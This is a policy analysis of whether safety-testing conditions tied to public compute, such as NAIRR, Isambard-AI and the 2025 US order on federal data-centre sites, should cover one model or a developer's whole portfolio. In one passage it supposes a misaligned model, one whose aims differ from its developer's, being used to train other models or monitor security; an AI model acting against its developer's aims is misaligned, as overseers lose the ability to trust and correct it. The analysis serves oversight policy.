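# Should safety testing tied to public compute cover one model or the whole developer?

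## Public compute, testing conditions and what a condition can cover

Public compute is computing power that a government owns, pays for or makes possible. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers want it because compute is one of their largest expenses. Building a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts.

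A government that offers compute can attach a testing condition, which obliges the recipient (the organisation that signs for the compute) to let someone test a model for safety or security risks. Testers might check whether the model can guide a novice towards a biological weapon, or find and exploit flaws in software. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed safety testing as one possible condition of access to public compute, but did not specify which models it should cover. That question becomes hard when a recipient makes several models and uses public compute for only some of the work.

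### Three ways to supply compute

The most direct form of public compute is time on machines that the state owns or funds. The UK's AI Research Resource is a suite of supercomputers for universities, companies and the public sector. Its first stage, a £250 million investment, centred on Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol, as Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*. Salmon adds that the government has promised to expand the programme to twenty times its 2025 size by 2030. Commercial startups can get machine time along with an investment from the UK Sovereign AI Fund, which offers up to one million hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, according to *Backing British AI Startups*.

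A state can also pay for machines it doesn't own, through credits, vouchers or subsidies for commercial cloud services. When the United States was planning its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared facility for academic researchers, *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, by Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, noted that the government could either run its own clusters or hand out credits for other providers' machines. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) found that vouchers from Chinese cities cut compute costs by 40 to 50%. In India, the government's press office, PIB, says that support for startups that build models covers up to 25% of their compute costs, in a mix of grants and equity.

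These sums buy very different amounts of compute. The Indian startup Sarvam AI won a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore (about 987 million rupees) to use 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs for six months, according to *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* in Outlook Business. Run continuously, those chips would supply roughly 18 million GPU hours over that period, whereas the British fund's maximum would run them for ten days.

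The third way is to supply land, power connections or permits, and let private companies build. The US Department of Energy announced that the investment company Brookfield would develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt AI campus on the federal Paducah site in Kentucky, with more than $100 billion from private investors (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). A federal agency has chosen the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for an AI data centre at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, according to World Nuclear News (*Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026).

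Davies and Vipra define public compute by the use of government funds, which would exclude Paducah. The wider definition includes it because the state still hands over something valuable and can write terms into the agreement. But the company that deals with the state at Paducah runs data centres, and AI developers come later as its customers. A testing condition there would bind a developer only if the operator had to impose the same condition on its customers.

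### How developers make a model

Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any particular task.

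Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers train it further on examples from one field, such as X-ray images, or reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones. Post-training needs less compute than pre-training, yet it can change what a model is able to do. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of o1, which OpenAI released in 2024 after training it to reason before it answered, and which did far better than earlier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that post-training accounts for between 10 and 20% of a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making it. A developer could therefore pre-train a model on a public supercomputer, add its most worrying skills elsewhere, and end up with a model quite different from the one the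 public machines produced.

Developers also use models to make other models. They generate synthetic (artificial) training data with an existing model or a simulation. In distillation, they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Researchers have distilled highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The student's developer needs only the teacher's outputs, not access to the computers that trained it.

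Before committing to a large training run, a company also experiments with ideas at small scale and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of this preparation at three companies. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total research spending on compute from stock-market filings and calculated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations, the likely efficiency of the chips and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU hour.

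| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The error bars are wide, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models. The figures also measure spending, and final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Even so, most of the spending at all three companies went on work other than the runs that produced released models. A condition that applied only when a recipient used public machines for a final run would cover none of that work.

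These steps can run on different machines, and sometimes different developers carry them out. Some companies pre-train on their own chips and others rent. So "a model made with public compute" needs a definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan list the questions that arise when a law counts a model's training compute, and most of them also arise when a contract requires tracing it. Does compute used for synthetic data or failed runs count? If a developer uses one model to find a better design and trains a second model on that design, does the second have the same status as the first?

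A contract can settle some of this with a derivative-model clause, which extends the testing duty to models built from a covered model or with its outputs. Such a clause would cover fine-tuning and distillation, but it would be hard to apply to experiments, because only knowledge of what works passes from the public machines to the private ones.

### Trigger and reach

A condition has a trigger and a scope. The trigger is what brings the duty into force, such as accepting an allocation of machine time. The scope is the set of models or activities the duty covers. The trigger does not determine the scope, so one project on a public supercomputer can create a duty that covers the whole company.

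In their work on AI legislation, Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish what triggers a law from what the law covers. They would rather regulate large developers as companies than regulate particular models, and their sample text applies to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced AI. But they also describe a hybrid in which a single model triggers rules for the whole company. Such a law could apply to any developer that has trained one model with 10²⁶ operations, or with at least $100 million of compute, and then govern all of that developer's risky activities, including how it guards its secrets and vets its staff.

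The NAIRR proposal by Anderljung and colleagues includes an early example of a condition on public compute. They wanted outside researchers to be able to study and audit large models through a shared platform, and suggested that NAIRR could expect any model trained with its compute to be available there. That condition would apply only to models trained with the public compute. They also suggested offering government agencies compute or data in return for access to some of the agencies' more influential models. An agency that accepted compute on those terms would have to give access to models that might never have run on the public machines.

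Four reaches are possible for a testing condition:

| Reach | What testers may examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Models made with the public compute | A startup trains a translation model on a national supercomputer, and testers get that model only. |
| Site-level | Models handled at a particular facility | A company rents space in a data centre on federal land, and testers may examine whatever it trains or runs there. |
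| Developer-level | All the recipient's models, on any machines | Testers may also examine the chatbot that the startup trained on its own chips. |
| Developer with affiliates | The same, plus models of companies under common ownership or control | Testers may also examine a model that the startup's parent company trained. |

The suitable reach of a testing condition depends partly on the form of supply. Cloud credits aren't tied to a fixed facility, so a site-level condition has little to apply to. On leased land, the site is the benefit, so site-level terms are the natural choice, and a 2025 US order on federal sites used them. The rows of the table are not strictly cumulative. For example, a site-level term can cover a privately funded model but miss later work on that model once the developer moves it to another building.

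### Narrow terms or wide ones

The first argument for narrow terms is that they match the size of the benefit. A state that pays a quarter of the compute bill for one model has a good claim to examine that model and a much weaker claim to examine models it did nothing to support. Testing fewer models also means less work for the testers and for the engineers who prepare each model. Davies and Vipra warn that overly restrictive terms could deter valuable research. Toner and Fist, writing after a series of workshops on how to regulate the most advanced AI, worried that onerous rules on large clusters of leading-edge chips would push developers towards other hardware that regulators would find harder to track. A developer that can afford private machines can avoid a public compute condition even more easily, by declining the offer. Those that cannot afford them are often small. The Ada Lovelace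 Institute heard from its interviewees that most researchers and startups need only modest clusters, and they have few people to spare for testing. At a university, developer-wide terms could bring every laboratory's models under the testing duty because one laboratory received an allocation, a problem familiar from US ethics review of human research.

The argument for covering the whole developer is that a model's dangers do not depend on who paid for the chips. Under a model-level condition, a recipient could put its harmless work on the public machines and its riskier work on its own. This splitting defeats the condition whether or not the recipient means it to. Toner and Fist point to a precedent in banking, where a duty to report transactions above $10,000 led people to break large payments into smaller ones. Some risks also come from models in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine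 a developer with a highly capable autonomous model that knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker model that does. Testers who saw only one of them might find little to worry about, but the two together could be a serious threat. A flaw in one model can also affect the rest of the company, for instance when a developer uses a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from the developer's) to train new models or monitor its security. Testers with access only to the publicly supported model would see only part of these risks.

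Ball and Ramakrishnan are writing about statutes, though, and their case is weaker for a contract, which a company can decline. Their $1 billion spending trigger deliberately exempts small companies, but startups and universities are the most likely to accept public compute. They argue that developers would struggle to stay under the limit by spreading spending across several companies, because courts and regulators already look through such structures in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and any attempt would be obvious with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. A compute programme with many small recipients could not count on such attempts being obvious.

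A government could partly address this problem by combining two triggers, an option that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise for statutes. The developer-level duty would then apply only to developers that take public compute and also spend more than a set amount on AI. Smaller recipients would have to test only the supported model. This would spare university laboratories and startups the broader duty, but it would give the largest developers, which have the most compute of their own, the strongest reason to decline public compute.

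## What today's public compute programmes ask of their users

Neither NAIRR's project rules nor the access terms of Isambard-AI, the UK's most powerful public machine, require users to have their models tested for safety. Both programmes impose duties on publication, lawful use and security, most of which are tied to a single approved project. A testing condition added to these rules would therefore probably cover one model rather than the whole developer, unless its drafters deliberately made it broader.

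### NAIRR and open research

NAIRR opened as a pilot in 2024 and has since supported more than 800 research projects, according to the National Science Foundation, which leads it. A lead researcher applies for a team with a proposal of up to three pages. At least two reviewers assess it, and a committee matches successful projects to machines. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the main conditions: users must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, finish within 12 months and make their research products openly available. Startups and small businesses can apply if they hold federal grants, according to *NAIRR Program*, a call posted by ALCF, the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory.

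Reviewers consider whether a project fits NAIRR's priorities, whether the method is feasible, whether the team is ready and experienced, and how much compute the project needs. None of the criteria concerns the harm the resulting model could do. NAIRR has mostly treated safety as a research topic. In its first call, the NAIRR Pilot gave priority to work on safe and trustworthy AI, such as testing AI systems or making them harder to attack. A team could therefore receive compute to test other people's models without having to allow tests of its own.

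Some of NAIRR's machines also belong to ACCESS, a wider NSF programme that shares out research computing. Under ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), each user agrees to the rules online and confirms them every 12 months. Users may do only the work described in their approved project, which must be open research or teaching, and they may not use the machines for financial gain. Lead researchers must vet everyone they add to a project. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose access.

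These promises come from individuals. A graduate student can promise to behave well on a shared machine but can't commit the university to opening its other models to testers. A developer-level condition would need a signature from someone with authority over the whole institution.

### Isambard-AI and the institution's signature

Researchers' institutions are already the contracting party for use of the British machine. Under the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, a researcher who clicks to accept does so on behalf of their employer and warrants that they have the authority to do it. Most of the duties still concern one research project, normally one with an award from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. Bristol could write a condition covering the whole developer without changing the contracting party. It would have more trouble relying on a researcher's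 click, because few researchers have the authority to commit their university to outside testing of all its models.

The institution promises to follow the EU's AI Act and any British AI law where they apply, to share useful results with the public, and not to use the machine commercially. A legal duty to test a model would apply to the developer wherever it trained that model, so the promise to follow AI law adds little except the threat of losing access.

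Another term, which is closer to inspection, requires users to give Bristol information about their "Material" when it reasonably asks, so that it can check that they are keeping to the terms. Material means the software and data that users bring to the machine and the results they derive there, which presumably include the weights of a model they train. Bristol may also pass details to UKRI or, where the law requires it, to other authorities. But a right to information is weaker than a right to run tests, and this one covers only what has passed through the machine, so it would not extend to a second model on the company's own chips.

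The grant that pays for Isambard-AI also has an ethics clause. The published excerpt, the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, requires the university and its funder to identify ethical issues in "the Project" and obtain any approval it needs. The Project covers buying, installing and running the computer but expressly excludes users' research, so the clause does not apply to that research. The document also lists AI safety research among the computer's purposes and the government's AI safety body among its intended users. Government testers can therefore use Isambard-AI, but its terms give them no right to examine the models that other people train there.

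In UKRI's *AI open access call* of 2026, one of the four criteria for choosing projects was how applicants would handle ethical or responsible research. Other applicants to the same competition assessed the proposals, each reviewing up to five. This checks a plan before the model exists. Once work begins, monitoring can be mostly about usage. According to UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*, a group of research fellows will share 6 million GPU hours over three years, and officials will regularly check how much of the award each fellow uses.

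Companies can get time on the British machines despite the ban on commercial use. UKRI offers small firms up to 20,000 GPU hours to develop AI products before they go on sale. The London startup Cosine has 500,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI to train a coding model (Tarre, 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*). The government's venture arm also obtained an option to take part in Cosine's next funding round. That option concerns the whole company, so the state has already negotiated an arrangement that extends beyond the model it is helping to train. Since Isambard-AI's general terms contain no testing condition, any testing duty on Cosine would have to come from its own agreement with the government or the terms of its award.

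| | NAIRR research projects | ACCESS | Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | Lead researcher applies for a team | Each user, every year | A user, on behalf of an institution |
| What the duties attach to | Approved project | User and approved project | Mainly the research project |
| Publication | Research products must be open | Open research intended for publication | Useful results must be public |
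| Safety or ethics | Mainly a research topic | General duty to obey the law | Must follow AI laws and government guidance |
| Testing of resulting models | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Empire AI, a New York computing consortium of research institutions, requires its users to meet ethical standards consistent with their own institutions' policies, according to Harrison's *Terms and conditions of use of Empire AI resources*. If a member university had a policy of testing its AI models, that policy could also apply on the shared machine, but this term would not require tests from a university without one.

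### Publication as a partial substitute

The duty to publish partly serves as a testing condition, because if a team releases its model's weights, a safety institute can download and test them without asking permission. But a "research product" or a "useful result" might be a paper or a dataset, which would leave the institute with no model to test. Testing after release is also too late to prevent some dangers, since nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.

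A duty to publish could conflict with safety. Suppose a university team trains a biology model and finds that it gives unusually good advice on making toxins. NAIRR's first call required all project results to be open and publishable, with no stated exception for a finding like this. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw the problem in 2022 and proposed a shared platform where outsiders could study a model without getting a copy, and where NAIRR would restrict and monitor access to the models most open to misuse. A programme that added testing to its present terms would need to schedule the tests before publication and let a team withhold a dangerous result.

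### How much compute the public programmes provide

The table below compares public allocations with private training. The dollar values for public allocations assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU hour, which Denain and Wu used for Chinese companies. The GPU hours for those companies are Denain and Wu's spending estimates divided by the same price. The last row is an illustrative example within the pre-training range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

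| Use of compute | GPU hours | Rental value |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's example of a course for 150 students | 3,000 | $4,500–9,000 |
| UK Gateway route for first-time users, maximum | 10,000 | $15,000–30,000 |
| UK Rapid Access route for small firms, maximum | 20,000 | $30,000–60,000 |
| Cosine's allocation | 500,000 | $0.75–1.5 million |
| UK open access call, maximum per project | 1.4 million | $2.1–4.2 million |
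| Z.ai's final training runs over a year | 9–18 million | about $27 million |
| MiniMax's final training runs over a year | 11–21 million | about $32 million |
| One leading model, on 100,000 chips for 60 days | 144 million | $216–432 million |

The largest project in the British open call would receive about 1% of the compute in the last row. A company with 100,000 chips uses 1.4 million GPU hours in 14 hours. India has subsidised more compute for a single company, Sarvam, whose roughly 18 million GPU hours are about as many as the Chinese developers used for their final runs.

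The size of their machines limits what most programmes can offer. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, according to the government's guide *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, and could supply about 48 million GPU hours a year if every chip ran continuously. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a plausible rate for this type in 16-bit arithmetic, the whole machine would perform roughly 7 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. That is below the 10²⁶ that Ball and Ramakrishnan give as a possible legal threshold for a single model. NAIRR has less compute to offer. The five federally supported systems that Dahan and colleagues list with Nvidia's H100 or Grace Hopper chips have 1,360 of them in total, and NAIRR users share at least some of these machines with other researchers.

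The leading companies don't need these programmes. In NAIRR, Anthropic and OpenAI are among the private partners that supply researchers with access to models. Offering these companies supercomputer time would therefore give a government little leverage to test their models.

Startups are in a much weaker bargaining position. The British scheme for them drew more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours within three months of launch, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much, even with no other users. Given this demand, the government could probably require safety testing and still allocate all of the machine's time, though the startups with the most private funding might be the first to drop out.

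The value of a small award limits how much testing a programme can reasonably require. A firm on the Rapid Access route gets compute worth perhaps $60,000 at most, and preparing all its models for outside testers could cost a good part of that in staff time. Even in the larger open call, UKRI caps compute at 45% of eligible costs for a small firm developing a product and 35% for a medium-sized one. The firm pays the rest, which strengthens its case for limiting the testing duty to the supported project.

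A small allocation can contribute to a capable model. A startup could download a strong pre-trained model and use the public machine only for post-training, which needs far less compute. Testing only the largest allocations would miss a model worth testing.

### Proposals for safety duties

The most detailed proposal for NAIRR came before the pilot began. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, recommended that safety duties rise with the amount of compute used. They argued that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more good or harm. A model's intended use is a poorer guide to its effects, because people can use it for other purposes, such as using a drug discovery tool to design toxic substances.

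In the lowest proposed tier, researchers would describe their plans and sign a code of conduct, and NAIRR would spot-check their compute use. Projects in the highest tier would go through a longer review, follow the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and agree on publication policies. NAIRR could also require an outside audit or a red-team exercise, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Another option would be to give a few dozen researchers early access and pay them for any flaws they found.

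Heim and Anderljung did not set specific thresholds. They suggested a fraction of the compute used in the final training run of the best current models, with different levels for different fields, since a leading protein-folding model needs much less compute than a leading language model. If the illustrative leading model above were the benchmark, a 10% threshold would exempt every project in the British open call. A 1% threshold would too, though the largest project would fall just below it.

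Under this proposal, a bigger allocation brings more duties for the project it supports, but not for the recipient's other models. This leaves two gaps. A team that did a tenth of its training on NAIRR and the rest on rented chips would fall into a low tier if NAIRR counted only the hours it provided. A developer could also split one large effort into several modest applications, which the British call would allow because it doesn't limit how many applications an organisation can submit. NAIRR could close the first gap by counting all the compute used for a supported model, and the second by adding together an organisation's related projects. Both fixes would require recipients to disclose more about their other work, but neither would require them to submit an unrelated model for testing.

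NAIRR's present rules resemble the lowest tier of this scheme, since applicants describe their project and accept conditions on how they use the compute. The rules don't require an audit or red-team exercise for the largest projects. Anderljung and colleagues' plan for a shared platform applied to individual models, as the tiers do, while Davies and Vipra did not specify whether to cover one model or the whole developer.

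NSF is replacing the NAIRR pilot with a permanent programme, which is an occasion to revisit NAIRR's terms. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) offered up to $35 million over five years for an operations centre, whose tasks include setting "appropriate security requirements for users, partners, and resources". The centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead, could tighten rules on accounts and access as part of that task. But NSF and other federal agencies set NAIRR's goals and requirements, so a duty to submit models for testing would probably have to start with them.

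## The 2025 US order on federal sites: testing tied to a place

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. It told the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease federal land to private companies for "frontier AI data centers", and called for the leases to include a testing condition tied to the site. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before the Department of Energy had invited bids, so the condition never applied to any of that department's leases. The condition's wording is still useful to anyone drafting a site-level condition, because a few verbs determined which of a company's models the government could examine.

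### The lease terms

*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) asked each department to find at least three sites. Companies were to start building by 1 January 2026 and reach full operation by the end of 2027. The order defined a frontier AI data centre as one that could produce, within a reasonable time, a model roughly as good as the best of its day. Because this definition depends on what the data centre can do, a company that used such a centre only to run a customer-service chatbot would still have faced the same lease terms.

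Section 4(h) set out ten of those terms. Companies would get land and help with permits, but they had to pay fair market value for the land, cover the cost of the agencies' environmental reviews, and buy enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour. A company paying the market price receives little subsidy to justify testing all its models. But a landlord has an ordinary interest in what tenants do on the property, which is a reasonable basis for a condition that covers only that property.

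The testing condition, in paragraph (v), required companies that owned or operated a frontier data centre to sign a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government's model-testing body, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. The memorandum was to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of models to assess risks to national security and other significant risks. The paragraph did not specify whether testers would get a model's weights or only a chat window, or whether they could test before release. Memorandums of this kind often record intentions without creating legally enforceable duties, so a company might have signed one and then offered AISI little.

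The two departments had to require the ten terms only as far as their legal powers allowed and the terms were consistent with national defence, national security or the public interest. An energy secretary who thought the memorandum would weaken national security by driving away the best bidders could have signed a lease without it.

### Five verbs

Paragraph (v) applied to models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site". A model had to meet only one of these descriptions.

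"Developed" covers training. The order's definition of an AI model had no minimum size, so "developed" would include small experiments, failed runs and models the company never released. One site could have hundreds of covered models, and the memorandum would have needed a way to choose which ones to test.

"Acquired" would cover a model that the company bought or downloaded for use at the site. It isn't obvious where a company acquires a model if its lawyers sign the licence in another state, but "stored" would usually cover the model once its weights were at the site.

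"Modified" covers post-training. Suppose a company pre-trains a model on its own chips in Texas, then uses the federal site to make it better at finding flaws in software. AISI could have evaluated the resulting model even though most of the computation took place on private land. A condition limited to models pre-trained with public compute would not cover that model.

"Run" probably extends the condition furthest. Large developers serve a popular model from many data centres at once, so a chatbot trained entirely elsewhere would come under the memorandum as soon as one copy answered users from the federal site. If a company used the site for its ordinary business, this could cover most of the models its customers use. But if the developer first ran a model there on launch day, AISI would have had no claim under this verb to test it before launch.

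"Stored" goes further still, since it covers a backup copy that nobody uses.

A model trained and kept elsewhere meets none of the five descriptions. A company could therefore use splitting to avoid tests of its riskier models, but it would have to keep every copy of them away from the site. That is easier for a company with a dozen data centres than for a startup with one. A company could also unintentionally change what the government may test by moving a service to another building where electricity is cheaper.

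The paragraph had no clause on derivative models either. A model developed at the site would presumably have stayed covered by the memorandum after leaving, because it had still been developed there. If the company then fine-tuned it in another building, AISI and the company could have disagreed about whether the result was still the same model.

### Work performed on the site

The list of verbs also applied to models handled "in the course of work performed on the site". Lawyers usually assume that every phrase in a legal text has some effect. "At the site" already covers models on the local machines, so the extra words most likely cover models on machines elsewhere.

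If an engineer at the federal site controls a training run on the company's private cluster in another state, the phrase probably covers the model, because the engineer's work happens on the site even though the model is never there. By the same logic, if staff at the site write code with the help of another company's model over the internet, they are arguably running that model in the course of their work. That would be an odd result, because the company that signed the memorandum would have no power to let AISI test the other company's model.

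Distillation is a harder case. Suppose a teacher model runs at the federal site and produces thousands of worked examples, and a team elsewhere trains a student model on them. The memorandum would clearly cover the teacher. AISI could argue that producing the examples was part of developing the student. The company could reply that the work on the site ended when the examples were finished. The company's reading seems slightly more natural, because the student is trained elsewhere.

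Even on a generous reading, the phrase does not extend a site-level condition to the whole developer. If a separate team builds an unrelated model on private machines and nobody at the federal site takes part, no work on the site connects that model to the lease, and common ownership isn't enough.

The phrase also appears in paragraph (iv), which required companies to follow security standards for their buildings, equipment, data and model weights. Its list of verbs is almost the same, with "used" in place of "run". The extra words have an obvious purpose for security because they cover a laptop that an employee takes home, or weights that someone at the site copies to another office. The drafters may have reused the wording for testing without considering what it would mean for a model on a distant machine. A future drafter could avoid much of the doubt by stating whether the condition covers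 remote training and distillation.

### National-security assessments

Paragraph (vii) also required companies to collaborate with the government, as appropriate, on recurring assessments of the national-security implications of "AI models developed on Federal sites". "Developed" is only the first of the five verbs in paragraph (v), which lists "modified" separately. A company could therefore argue that these assessments did not cover a model it had only fine-tuned on federal land. They almost certainly did not cover a finished model that was only run there.

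The table applies the three paragraphs to some likely cases. The answers are based on the wording because no agency or court ever had to interpret it.

| Where the work happens | Evaluation under (v) | Recurring assessment under (vii) | Security of weights under (iv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at the site | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained elsewhere, fine-tuned at the site | Yes | Uncertain | Yes |
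| Trained elsewhere, serves users from the site | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trained elsewhere, backup copy at the site | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trained elsewhere by staff working at the site | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| Trained elsewhere on outputs of a model at the site | Uncertain | Probably not | Uncertain |
| Trained and kept elsewhere, with no work at the site | No | No | No |

Paragraph (vii), on government use of the models, was broader. It required companies to commit to giving the government access for national-security purposes, on terms at least as good as the market rate, and the commitment extended to "critical resources derivative of such models". This was something like a derivative-model clause, but it served the government as a customer. Similar wording in paragraph (v) would have given AISI a much stronger claim to test a student model trained elsewhere.

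Paragraph (iv) of the order directed AISI to evaluate the security implications of publicly available models that it considered globally significant, a task not tied to any lease. Testers can obtain such models without a lease, so the site terms mattered most for models that companies had not released.

### Who would have signed

The order required "non-Federal parties owning or operating" a frontier data centre to sign the memorandum, and defined non-Federal parties as private companies that had a contract with one of the two departments. But it also allowed for several companies sharing a site. The leasing rules could not require the owner of a data centre to be the same company as its operator, or as the companies working there. The criteria for choosing bids included plans for AI training by the applicant "or third-party partners".

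If an investment firm owned the building, a data centre company operated it, and an AI developer rented the chips, the owner and the operator would sign the memorandum. The developer, which holds the weights and knows how it trained the model, would not. The operator's promise to AISI to facilitate evaluations would not entitle it to hand over the developer's model. Its contract with the developer would probably forbid that, and encryption might make it impossible. The memorandum would therefore cover the right model but not bind the company that developed it.

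Paragraph (viii) of the order would also have made the problem more common. It required owners and operators to plan how they would offer spare compute to startups and small firms on nondiscriminatory terms. Any model that a startup trained or ran on those machines would have come under paragraph (v), even if the startup had never dealt with the government.

The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, which requires the company that signs a contract to impose the same duty on its subcontractors or customers. The order came close to this for finance. Paragraph (vi) required companies to report on investors involved in developing the models that operated at the site, which an operator could do only by questioning its tenants. Paragraph (v) had no such mechanism for testing. Adding one would have had a drawback, because some customers would have preferred a private building where nobody asked what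 they were running.

The gap would close if an AI developer leased the land and ran the data centre itself. Its memorandum would then resemble the later testing agreements between developers and CAISI, but cover only models connected with the site.

### Solicitations after the order

Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), a law firm's briefing from the day after Biden signed the order, suggested that it might be common ground between the Biden and Trump administrations. The Trump administration did keep the idea of leasing federal land for AI, but its published plans for the Energy Department's sites have not included the testing memorandum.

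The change was visible before the revocation. In April 2025 the Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) invited comments on 16 possible sites. Its outline of lease terms kept the principle that companies should pay all costs, but did not mention a memorandum on testing. The department asked companies about cooling, power and preferred lease lengths, and whether they could share compute with researchers.

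In July the department chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It issued solicitations for them between September and the end of October. All four solicitations described the purpose of the lease as building, operating and eventually removing data centres and energy plants, according to *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, a comparison by another law firm, Perkins Coie. The department was to judge proposals on technology, finance and plans for getting permits.

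The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), the solicitation for Oak Ridge, requires the lessee to get written approval for any sublease, build to the department's security requirements, and let officials enter the property at reasonable times. Its general lease requirements do not include a duty to submit models for testing. The right of entry is a weak substitute, because it gives officials access to the property but no right to test the models on its servers.

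The rules on foreign ties are much stricter. Bidders must disclose the foreign connections of every project participant and report changes within 15 business days, and the department can review those connections throughout the lease. The solicitation also cites a statutory ban that, for some department programmes, covers anyone under common ownership or control with a blacklisted entity. The department is therefore familiar with conditions that cover companies and their affiliates. At Oak Ridge it applied such conditions to foreign influence but left model risks out of its general lease requirements.

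The department could still have some influence over AI developers because it must approve subleases. It could reject a subtenant that would not agree to testing. But a developer that rents chips by the hour, without taking over part of the building, would probably not count as a subtenant, so the department would need a separate term to cover cloud customers.

A testing term might also have made bids less attractive on the two factors the department ranked highest, the financial return to the government and the bidder's financial strength. Together, these outweighed all the other factors. A bidder that expected testing to put off customers might have offered less rent.

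The government did look for other benefits from AI companies. In its Oak Ridge solicitation, it asked for opportunities to support the neighbouring national laboratory's computing needs from as early as October 2028. In Idaho, applicants could propose to provide computing resources (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*). Testing would instead have given the government information about the risks of models that companies build or run on the land.

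The solicitations were not the final contracts. In Idaho, the department planned to negotiate long-term leases that would set out each side's rights and responsibilities, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. The Oak Ridge solicitation also left reporting duties to the final lease, so officials could have added a testing term during negotiations. But they are not currently pursuing the private proposals they requested for Oak Ridge. By August 2026 the department had turned to sites in Ohio and Kentucky, according to Pounds' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

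Infrastructure companies still lead the projects that have advanced. The Department of Energy named no AI developer and no testing duty when it announced the Paducah deal with Brookfield. At Savannah River, Amentum's consortium includes the digital infrastructure company DC BLOX, but World Nuclear News reported no model developer among its members. If the government restored paragraph (v) word for word at either site, the companies signing the memorandum might have no models of their own to test. The Paducah campus is not due for completion until 2031, which leaves time to write testing into the agreements with the developers that eventually use it.

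## AI laws and testing agreements: covering the model or the company

The largest AI developers already have safety duties under American state law and European law, and five of them have agreed to let CAISI test their models. The drafters of these rules also had to choose between covering a model and covering a company. Training one very large model brings a developer under the law in California and, from January 2027, in New York, but most of the developer's duties apply only to its models of that size. Neither state gives officials a right to test a model themselves.

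### The argument for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to the usual way of identifying dangerous models, which is to count the operations used in training. California's legislature took that approach in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a late amendment required that the compute also cost more than $100 million.

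Training compute was a fair guide to ability while developers improved their models mainly by pre-training bigger ones, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it is becoming a worse guide. OpenAI's o1, released around the time of the veto, does better the longer it computes before answering, and this "inference compute" doesn't count as training. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at coding. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also see no reason to assume that dozens or hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large one.

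A law could specify dangerous abilities instead of counting operations. But researchers disagree about how to measure an ability such as deception, and developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought new duties. A condition on public compute could create the same incentive if recipients had to submit a model only after their own tests found something alarming.

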